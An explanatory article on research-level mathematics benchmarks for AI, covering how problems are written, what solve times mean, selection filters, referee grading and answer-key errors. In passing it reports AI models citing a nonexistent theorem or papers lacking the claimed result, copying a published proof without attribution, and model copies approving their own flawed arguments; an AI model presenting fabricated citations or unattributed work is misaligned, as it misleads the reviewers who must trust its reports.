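# Research mathematics problems written by experts as a test of AI, and what solve times show

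## Benchmarks, research problems and solve times

Research mathematics benchmarks are collections of hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians write to test how well AI systems reason. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Another is First Proof, whose academic organisers give AI systems sets of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists several more, including Benchmarks in Leipzig, which has 100 questions from 49 contributors. People who write such problems often describe their difficulty by how long they take to solve, such as an afternoon for a specialist or a month for the author.

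A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with fixed rules for scoring, on which people compare AI systems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that most of the public evidence on AI and mathematics comes from announcements, which cover successes but not failures and often omit the number of attempts and the amount of human help. A benchmark tests every system on the same tasks and counts the failures, but a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful over time.

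### How the older tests wore out

For years, the problems used to test AI on mathematics usually came from school textbooks, state and national exams, olympiads and undergraduate problem sets, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Two collections, GSM8K and MATH, became standard. The dataset notes in *SPOT* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, describe GSM8K as grade-school word problems with short numerical answers, 1,319 of them in its test part, and MATH as contest problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects. By November 2024, the top models scored above 90% on both, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced a replacement benchmark.

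Tests that require the model to write its proof in a formal, computer-checkable language stayed difficult only a little longer. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that the best score on miniF2F, a set of formalised olympiad problems, rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% four years later. Four systems are reported to have solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench.

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two models are level and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The study deliberately uses a cautious standard error, in which GSM8K's 1,319 questions count as only about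 36 (the square root). If the best model scored 97% on GSM8K and the fifth-best 95%, R would be about 0.44 and the index about 0.83, which is in the study's band for high saturation.

Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in that study were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but the groups compared also differed in age, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to expert curation.

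In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school pupils. Former medallists marked its answers and gave it 35 of 42 points, which OpenAI describes as gold-medal level. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification.

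For a while, problems written by specialists could separate models that contest problems no longer could, or at least left room for higher scores. In November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of FrontierMath. Scores that are all this low do not separate models either, a condition Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, but better models can end it. As late as April 2026, *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reported scores below 10% on 25 research-level problems for models that were close to perfect on the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It concluded that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities", but that was no longer true by the end of the year.

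In October 2026, the best of five systems in the third round of tests by First Proof (2026) solved nine of ten research problems within 24 hours, and together the five solved all ten. AI systems now also settle open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude in November 2026. They still fail on many others. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 conjectures chosen from the problems collected under Paul Erdős's name. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per conjecture, and four other models settled none.

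### What makes a problem a research problem

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call contest questions "an artificial domain", remote from what researchers do. Liu notes that contests, unlike research, have a fixed syllabus, a large archive of past problems to practise on, and a guaranteed solution to every problem.

One problem in the second First Proof batch, about the long-run behaviour of a heat equation with random noise, required a combination of knowledge that no syllabus covers. It needed three mathematicians because some had the idea for the proof while others knew how to obtain the estimates it relied on, according to the statement they supplied for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

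Research problems also differ from olympiad problems in length. Olympiad contestants get nine hours for six problems. Research proofs run from a few pages to hundreds, and one wrong lemma near the beginning invalidates every result that depends on it. It is also hard to tell partway through a proof whether a partial result is worth anything.

The most fundamental difference between contest and research problems is probably that research problems have no known method of solution. Contest techniques recur in different forms, whereas a technique that solved one research problem often fails on a similar one. A research problem may also have no solution. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

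Benchmark problems are less open-ended than this. In the First Proof batches, each problem's author already has a short proof, about five pages at most in the first batch, eight in the second and twelve in the third. Most of the first ten problems were lemmas from larger works, and many would not have been publishable alone. The wording can also help. One problem in the second batch opens with "Prove that √3 is the infimum", which tells the solver that the statement is true and what the exact value is. Another opens with "Prove or disprove", so the solver has to find out whether the statement is true.

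In these tests, someone has also already chosen the question. The First Proof organisers describe proving a well-formed statement as the last and best-specified stage of research, after finding the question and building a framework in which to answer it. Tao likewise ranks theory building at least as highly as problem solving. A high score is therefore evidence of an ability to prove statements that others thought worth proving, which is a large part of a mathematician's job but not all of it.

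### Final-answer, proof and open problems

Manrique and colleagues use a puzzle about rulers in their benchmark that illustrates the kinds of problem involved. The ruler has marks at whole-number positions, and no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart.

The solution to a final-answer problem is a number or other object that a program can check. One example is to find the length of the shortest ruler with four marks on which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. The answer is 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. FrontierMath consists of far harder problems of this kind.

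Proving that no ruler of length 5 works is a proof problem. Its solution is a written argument, and someone has to judge whether it is correct. Here, four marks make six pairs, and six different whole-number distances cannot all lie between 1 and 5. A person who found the answer 6 by trying out rulers might never have noticed this. A persistent concern about final-answer problems is that people can solve them without knowing why the answer is correct.

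The final task is to give a formula for the shortest length for any number of marks. Mathematicians have proved upper and lower bounds, but nobody has a formula, so this is an open problem, meaning one that nobody is known to have solved when it is set.

An open problem is one that nobody has solved, and it can ask for either a final answer or a proof. Sometimes the setter can choose which. For example, mathematicians know that the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match is 5, 6 or 7, but they do not know which. A number alone would not be enough as a solution, since anyone can guess among three. Adamczewski and Bloom instead turned the question into three conjectures, one for each value, to prove or refute in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

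### Four things called solve time

"This problem takes a week" can mean at least four things.

*Estimated human time* is an expert's guess at how long a suitable person would need to solve a problem. The claim that FrontierMath problems take specialists "hours or days" is one such estimate.

*Measured human time* is the time identified people took, whether they recorded it while working or reported it afterwards. A reported time can differ widely from a guess, even for the same problem. The two logicians behind Problem 1 of the second First Proof batch took several days to find their example, while a referee estimated that an expert who knew certain recent papers well enough could do it in a few hours.

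*Run time* is the clock time an AI system spends on a problem. In Liu's case studies, it ranges from 44 minutes to about five days. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result for the 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. That figure measures the amount of computing, expressed in hours, and may differ from the clock time.

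*Problem age* is the calendar time between the posing of an open problem and its solution.

These times can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a combinatorialist ended a 1996 paper with a question about networks. In 2026, a benchmark editor shows it to a specialist, who guesses that the right person would need a working week to answer it. Two mathematicians then settle it, recording a total of 400 hours in their diaries, most of them spent on an approach that failed. Before they publish, the editor gives an AI system only the statement of the problem, and it returns a correct proof two hours later.

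| Kind of solve time | In the invented case | In hours |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | two hours | 2 |
| Estimated human time | one working week | 40 |
| Measured human time | 400 hours between two people | 400 |
| Problem age | 30 years | about 263,000 |

The largest figure is more than 100,000 times the smallest, but all the figures are correct because they measure different things. The 30 years are calendar time, including nights, holidays and perhaps two decades when nobody thought about the question. The specialist's estimate assumed someone who starts with the right approach, which the two mathematicians had to find first. The system may have run a hundred copies of a model in parallel, in which case its two hours amount to 200 hours of machine work. So "AI did in two hours what had stood for 30 years" is accurate, but readers can learn very little from it about how hard the problem was.

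### Why people measure in time anyway

Contest problems already have difficulty ratings. Epoch AI merged the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a training website, with those of an American olympiad coach, and reported that publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or lower. No comparable scale exists for research problems. A number theorist has no way to compare the difficulty of a problem about random heat equations with that of one of her own, and few people could grade both.

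Solve time seems to offer a measure of difficulty that is comparable across fields and that anybody can grasp without understanding the problem. The First Proof organisers asked contributors to the second batch to estimate the difficulty of their problems, and suggested using the time it had taken to solve them. Solve times may also allow comparisons with tasks outside mathematics, because with human times for enough tasks, researchers can express an AI system's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon.

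Using human solve times to predict AI progress assumes that problems that take people longer are also harder for AI. If this is false, the times still describe the effort of the people who worked on a problem, but they are a poor guide to which problem an AI system will solve next.

The √3 problem is a variant of an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted into a Möbius band. The original was open for almost 50 years. Richard Schwartz, who solved it and wrote the variant, spent about four years on the original, off and on. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that one who didn't might work on it for years. Three of the four AI systems in the second batch solved the variant within the 24-hour limit, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. The most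 relevant human comparison is therefore perhaps the time a graduate student who knew that proof would need, which nobody has measured.

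## How specialists write the problems

Mathematicians who write problems for FrontierMath must choose ones whose answers a program can check, which research does not require. Besiroglu and colleagues asked for original, unpublished problems whose answers are whole numbers or other objects that a computer can compare, such as matrices and symbolic expressions. The problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. This rules out good research questions with easily guessed answers, such as "yes" or 7.

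Most research questions are about whether something is true, and why. To turn one into a FrontierMath problem, the author has to find a number that is hard to get without answering the original question.

### Turning a question into a number

"Testing Artin's primitive root conjecture", a public sample in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, is about the order of a number modulo a prime. The order is the smallest positive exponent for which the number's power leaves remainder 1 on division by the prime. Powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4 and 1 on division by 7, so 2 has order 3. Powers of 3 leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 3 has order 6, the highest possible for that prime. Artin's conjecture is about how often a given number has the highest possible order as the prime changes. A simple script cannot mark a written proof, so the problem uses orders to define a set of primes, and the answer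 is a number that depends on the share of all primes in that set. A script can check its digits.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of proof problems with numerical follow-up questions. One of its problems is to find a formula for N(g), the number of different stable graphs of genus g that have exactly three edges. Geometers use stable graphs to record how a curve can break into pieces. A stable graph is a connected set of points and edges, where an edge may start and end at the same point. Every point carries a whole number, 0 or higher, and a point that carries 0 must have at least three edge-ends. The genus of the graph is the sum of the numbers on its points plus the number of independent circuits.

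There are only two graphs for genus 2. Both have two points, joined by three edges in one graph and by a single edge in the other, which also has a loop at each point. The follow-up questions ask for N(3), N(8) and N(10,000), which are 9, 114 and about 111 billion. A patient person can draw the nine graphs for genus 3, and a short program can list the 114 for genus 8, but there are too many to list for genus 10,000. The solver therefore needs a formula, which is what the original question was about.

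A numerical answer doesn't show whether the formula behind it is in closed form. One model submitted a closed formula, a cubic whose coefficients repeat in a cycle of six, and the human grader gave it full marks. Another submitted a formula that still contained a sum from 1 to g, and got two marks out of three. A computer can quickly evaluate a correct formula of either type at 10,000, so a benchmark that asked only for N(10,000) would score the two answers the same.

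Numerical answers may also make the problems less interesting. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its author's experience of helping to choose problems for contests with numerical answers, where he found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones. He was trying to explain why OpenAI's model o3-mini could solve 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, by OpenAI's count, when as far as he knew it could not solve any recent IMO problem. He guessed that many FrontierMath problems came down to a familiar idea and a careful calculation. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than ordinary users could.

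The mathematician who wrote the Artin problem replied that FrontierMath problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess. This mathematician had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint, while another contributor had admitted to not fully taking it in. The 1% figure is probably best read as a target that only some problems meet.

### Review and the four tiers

After an author submits a problem to FrontierMath, other mathematicians check the solution, look for ambiguities and shortcuts, and assess the difficulty rating. Epoch AI then sorts the problems into tiers. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Only Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

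FrontierMath at first had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 295 and 43 remained in June 2026, after a correction of faulty problems. About seven in eight problems are therefore below research level by Epoch AI's description, so a score on the whole set is weak evidence of ability in research mathematics unless the Tier 4 score is also given separately.

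Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that contributors to Epoch AI's Tier 4 problems earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. In May 2025, 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend and worked in groups of six to find problems that they could solve but the model could not. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level open question, and it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. The groups found ten problems that the model could not solve.

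Epoch AI asked participants to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues on harder versions that current AI strategies would fail to solve. The judges chose the winner of the best problem award partly by how long they expected the problem to go unsolved by AI.

### Lemmas from unfinished papers

First Proof requires proofs, so its problems don't need computable answers. They come from work in progress or work that was set aside unpublished. Larry Guth's problem in the second batch came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoc. Sucharit Sarkar took his problem from a paper in preparation. Most of the problem's difficulty lies in a new definition, and Sarkar wrote that once a solver understands what the definition describes, the rest is fairly easy to deduce.

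First Proof has raised the page limit on the human proofs with each batch, from about five pages originally to twelve in its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the original limit to the technical limitations of the AI systems then available to the public. A page limit only loosely limits difficulty, since a mathematician can spend months finding a three-page proof.

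Collecting problems this way is slow. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and answer only a few suitable questions a year, and experts have to grade every solution. For the second batch, contributors also had to write a complete proof and, before the tests, describe its novelty, strategy and difficulty. An expert refereed each human proof, and the organisers then chose ten problems, aiming for a balance of fields, regions and levels of difficulty.

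The questions in the first batch came from the organisers' own research. Each had to fit on about a page and have a short proof that its author was willing to release within weeks. The organisers' claim that the questions were "sampled from the true distribution" of what mathematicians are working on therefore seems too strong. But unlike most FrontierMath problems, the questions were not made up for a test.

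Contributors to First Proof also try their problems on AI models before the test. The first team tested roughly 20 questions on Gemini and GPT models, partly to find the limits of what the models could do. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues had authors query several current models between 23 and 30 April 2026, with a limit of 30 minutes. They wanted to know whether a model could understand the problem, and whether a standard method or a similar published proof would settle it. They dropped two candidate problems because the results followed quickly from published work. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the benchmark.

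Gilbert, who contributed a problem, describes this stage in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The team had about 20 candidates and considered a problem "broken" if a leading model could solve it or came close. Authors reworded their questions to get the best results from the models, and one found that the models could solve his problem once it was suitably phrased. They didn't break Gilbert's problem, but they were struggling with only one step, and she suspected from the pace of OpenAI's results in combinatorics that models would soon manage that step too. Her problem was placed in a separate set for the public to experiment with.

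The trial was weaker than the real test a month later. It did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on terms that kept the problems private, and "no current model solved it" meant only that the models tried had failed within half an hour. The systems in the real test had up to 24 hours for the set, and together they solved seven of the ten problems.

### Riemann-Bench and its changing scores

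Riemann-Bench, from the data company Surge AI, is a private set of 25 research problems with answers that a program can check. Mathematics professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with PhDs wrote the problems, drawing on questions from their own research that had often taken them weeks. Two other experts then had to solve each problem without seeing the author's solution. This is a stricter check than reading a solution and agreeing with it, but it would be hard to do for several hundred problems.

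The published sample problem is about algebraic objects built from infinite series, and it asks for a count that depends on classifying them. The solver has to show that every object splits into pieces from a short list, use three conditions to rule out most combinations of pieces, and count the rest. *Riemann-Bench* describes a model that replaced the given setting with a theory of "generalized scales", cited a nonexistent theorem, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by orders of magnitude.

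In April 2026 all seven models in the paper scored between 2% and 6%, averaged over 100 runs per problem. By October the leaderboard for *Riemann-Bench* had GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 74.4%. That looks like a twelvefold improvement in six months, but the old models had improved as well:

| Model | Paper, April 2026 | Leaderboard, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
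| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |

Surge AI's *How we designed Riemann-bench* gives the likely reason. Earlier runs stopped after an hour, and the company later removed this limit and repeated the tests at times when the models were running more reliably. GPT 5.2 went from joint last to first among the older models. The best result is about 37 points above GPT 5.2's new score, roughly half of the apparent rise of 68. The increase is still large, but the original conclusion that research-level mathematics was beyond the models of April 2026 rested partly on the time limit.

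### Three other collections

The remaining benchmarks fall between commissioned puzzles and unpublished lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the problems | What the solver submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 338 problems | Written for the benchmark | A number or other checkable object |
| First Proof | 10 problems per batch | Contributors' unpublished research | A proof |
| Riemann-Bench | 25 problems | Questions from the authors' research | A closed-form answer |
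| IMProofBench | 77 problems with 129 follow-up questions | From graduate oral-exam questions to open problems | A proof, then final answers |
| Soohak | 439 problems | Paid authors, plus problems bought in bulk | A final answer, or a diagnosis of what is wrong with the question |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | 100 questions | Unpaid authors, building on published research | A number, polynomial or formula |

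*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 439 problems. Of these, 340 form the Challenge set, and the other 99 cannot be answered as they stand. Those 99 came from rejected submissions that contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit on them only for pointing out the flaw, and none of the eleven models in the study did so in at least half of its attempts.

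Soohak's problem writers said in interviews that they could once distil a hard problem from a single specialised paper. As models got better at searching the literature, the writers had to combine ideas from several papers or rely on what they called folklore, meaning steps that a professional could work out but that nobody has published as a theorem. One Challenge problem is to find the smallest space, in a certain family, that can contain a particular three-dimensional shape. According to its author, solving it probably means strengthening a known proof in a way that, as far as the author knows, has not been published. Problems like this often took a day or more to write.

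*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) excluded any question whose solution depended on unpublished work, so that models would not fail merely because they had never seen the source. Many contributors disliked this rule and would rather have asked about their current research. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues concluded that exercises based on public research had reached their limits as a test of the best models. In September 2026 the best models solved 91 of the 100 questions in a single run, up from 44 in May, although the later runs also had web search and code execution.

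### Choosing problems that models fail

Several of these projects chose problems partly because current models failed on them. This is reasonable for a test meant to last, but it lowers those models' scores.

Suppose editors collect 100 candidate problems. Today's model has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 easier problems and a 10% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones, so on average it solves 48 + 4 = 52. The editors run it once on every problem and keep only the problems it fails to solve, which leaves an average of 12 easier problems and 36 harder ones. A year later, a better model has a 90% chance of solving each easier problem and a 40% chance of solving each harder one.

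| | All 100 candidates | The 48 that the editors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model, first run | 52% | 0% |
| Today's model, second run | 52% | 27.5% |
| Next year's model | 70% | 52.5% |

The new model scores 18 points higher than the old one on the full set of candidate problems, and appears to score 52.5 points higher on the benchmark. More than half of the benchmark gap comes from luck, because the editors kept 12 problems that the old model can usually solve but happened to get wrong. Running the old model again corrects for this and reduces the gap to 25 points. The gap is still larger than 18 points because the editors threw out most of the problems on which both models do well.

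The example matters because models don't always solve the same problems from one run to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. In the Leipzig tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 questions in no more than three of 20 attempts each. A single attempt at one of those questions would usually have failed, making the question look too hard for the model.

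Benchmarks in Leipzig also offers a rough check of the prediction that scores rise on a second run. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five models got it right, and many kept revising their questions after seeing the models' replies. In those first runs, GPT-5.5 solved 44% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15% and Claude Opus 4.7 13%. When Surge AI later ran the same three models 20 times on every question, they were right in 52%, 20% and 15% of the runs. All three scores rose slightly, as expected with such a mild filter, though different settings may also explain part of the increase.

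Soohak used a stricter filter. A problem submitted through the main system entered the Challenge set only if it had defeated every model on a panel of large open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-OSS-120B was on that panel, yet it was right 11% of the time when it made three new attempts at each Challenge problem. Some of those successes may have been on problems that the organisers had bought in bulk rather than received through the main system.

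Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Son and colleagues report that open-weight models nearly keep up with closed ones on Soohak-Mini, an easier companion set, but fall well behind on the Challenge set. GPT-OSS-120B scored 61% on Soohak-Mini and 11% on the Challenge set, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% and 30%. Filtering explains part of the Challenge gap, because the organisers had removed the problems that GPT-OSS-120B could solve but had not done the same for Gemini. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kimi-2.5, an open-weight model that the paper does not name among those used for filtering, scored only 14% on the Challenge set.

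IMProofBench, by contrast, accepts problems regardless of whether current models can solve them, though authors can try a draft on a model to look for ambiguities. As a result, scores had less room to rise from the start, and GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems. That score alone doesn't show that IMProofBench is easier than a benchmark where the same model scores 10%, because the comparison also depends on how the editors of the other benchmark chose its problems. Epoch AI also does not select for difficulty to AI in its separate collection of open problems, where the criterion is whether mathematicians would care about a solution.

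A more radical solution is to choose the problems at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and gave the conjectures to three GPT models in turn, passing on only those still unresolved. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed a check by a further run of the same models. Random selection avoids the filter, but it also removes the authors and reviewers who make sure that a question is stated as intended. Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture left out a condition that its authors had probably taken for granted. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample".

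## How answers are checked and what wrong answer keys did to scores

The one-vertex graph was a correct answer to a badly stated question. Every large collection of hard problems contains some questions like this. Their effect on the score depends on whether a program marks the answers, as in FrontierMath, or specialists do, as in First Proof.

A model working on FrontierMath can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the solution. The grader runs the function for up to 30 seconds and compares the result with the stored answer. Epoch AI gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

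A model can score zero on a problem because of a technical failure rather than a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the benchmark's original version, lists 21 of 290 problems on which a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero because requests to the model kept failing, even after at least ten retries. By comparison, the model got about 29 problems right, for an overall score of 10%.

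### Right answers from unproved patterns

Automatic marking also gives full credit for reasoning that no mathematician would accept. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions a disc can be cut into by joining every pair of points on its edge with a straight line. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16, but six give 31. A solver who assumes the doubling continues, without trying to prove it, will get the five-point question right and the six-point question wrong using the same bad reasoning.

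Some early successes on FrontierMath's hardest tier were of this kind. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved three of its problems across all attempts. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Two later successes were on problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that he accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

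Models can also lose points by making plausible assumptions without trying to prove them. The expert who wrote one problem, still unsolved at the time, thought models failed on it for this reason. He had tried to prove the assumption they made in his own research and found that the truth was more subtle.

Changing the question is one way to test for a lucky shortcut. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Shortcuts probably matter less for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem in September 2026, and Pantone, who wrote it, found the solution fairly close to his own.

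### Two or three referees per proof

Some research problems have no known complete answer to store in an answer key. Problem 3 in First Proof's second batch asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about random sums is true. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for every p up to 1/3 might be about as hard as fully settling a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. The referees had to decide how much of an answer was enough, which a program could not have done.

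Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 referees for that batch, three per problem, from names the problems' authors had suggested. The four AI systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than expected because of a technical fault. The organisers replaced each system's name with an animal name and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. During a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026, referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then used their recommendations to give each solution one of four verdicts.

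Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tabulate all the verdicts and the recommendations behind them. Counting the verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Meaning | Passes? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | Yes | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes | 12 |
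| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | No | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | No | 19 |

A flawed proof passes if it needs only minor revisions, and some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine handing the proof to a mathematician who knows the field. The revision is minor if the referee would trust that person's correction without checking it, and major otherwise. A wrong constant in an otherwise sound estimate would normally be a minor revision, but a missing proof of the main lemma would be major even if the referee believes the lemma is true.

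By a count of their recommendations, referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 solutions, the UCLA team's answer to Sucharit Sarkar's problem. Two referees asked for minor revisions and one for major revisions, and the editors passed it. Referees agreed so often partly because nearly half the solutions were clear rejections and only three fell just short of passing.

Agreement among referees doesn't rule out an error that they all missed, and the AI proofs were hard to check. They tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that does not contain the claimed result. A referee who trusts the careful parts may not check the rest strictly enough. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the batch was "how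 hard it is to check these solutions".

AI referees would save much of this labour, but they can be very lenient with their own work. Jiang and colleagues built Ansatz, software that has several copies of a model work on a problem and normally has a separate model check their arguments. In one experiment on the second-batch problems, the copies reviewed their own arguments instead and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted arguments and rejected 20, and one of the seven problems counted as solved was removed from the list. The 206 were not a random sample, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten.

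### Separate scores and negative marks

The second batch used a single verdict to cover both mathematical errors and poor citation practice. Several solutions to Richard Schwartz's Möbius band problem borrowed phrasing from his published paper, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. The organisers said they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. But under their rules, a correct and comprehensible solution could get no worse than minor revisions, which counted as a pass.

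For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof had its referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, but in seven of those from ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that uses Astra among other models. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil had the most correct answers, but that about a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

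Negative marks were also new. They are meant to make a wrong proof score lower than no proof. If a correct solution scored 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, submitting a solution would raise a system's expected score only if the solution had more than a 50% chance of being right.

Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean, from another academic team, answered all ten and got four right. On the simplified scoring, Siege would have 3 − 2 = 1 point and MerLean 4 − 6 = −2. MerLean leads on the number of correct answers, the figure First Proof puts in its headline. A mathematician who has to read every proof a system returns might well prefer Siege.

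### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Epoch AI first corrected Tier 4's scores in January 2026, when it found faults in two of the tier's problems. The grader for one problem was wrong, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models had already given the right answer. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI tried a corrected version on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved it. Epoch AI also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as printed, but the problem's author had meant to ask a different question.

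The full review came after OpenAI found more errors than expected in its own testing, according to henry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were used to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted stage had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected or removed 42% of the original problems.

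| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Tier 4 had a slightly smaller share of faulty problems than the lower tiers, but they were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

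Many errors survived review by mathematicians and came to light only 19 months after the benchmark's release, probably in part because the models of 2024 were too weak to help find them. A benchmark's answer key is easiest to check when models can solve nearly all of its problems. If 40% of stored answers are wrong and a model solves only 2% of problems, nearly all its answers differ from the stored ones, so a disagreement leaves the chance that the stored answer is wrong at about 40%. If the model solves 90% of problems, a disagreement raises that chance to 87%. These figures assume that the model is equally good on sound and faulty problems and never matches a wrong stored answer.

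### How a wrong answer key caps the score

In the graph-counting problem from IMProofBench, the correct number of graphs for genus 8 is 114. If the problem's author had missed one and put 113 in the answer key, a model that correctly answered 114 would get no credit. Each error like this lowers the highest score a model can get by answering correctly.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, 40 have a wrong stored answer, so even a perfect model would score only 60. Model A can solve 90% of the problems, whether or not the stored answer is right, but it gets credit only on the 60 sound ones and scores 54. Model B can solve 60% and scores 36. Model C can solve only 50%, which gives it 30 points, but on ten of the faulty problems it makes the same mistake as the author and gets credit, so it scores 40 and ranks above Model B.

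| | Score with the faulty key | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 60 | 100 |
| Model A | 54 | 90 |
| Model B | 36 | 60 |
| Model C | 40 | 50 |

The faulty key shrinks the gap between A and B from 30 points to 18 and puts C ahead of B. The ranking stays the same if errors in the key lower every model's score by the same proportion, but it may change if some models repeat the author's mistakes more often than others.

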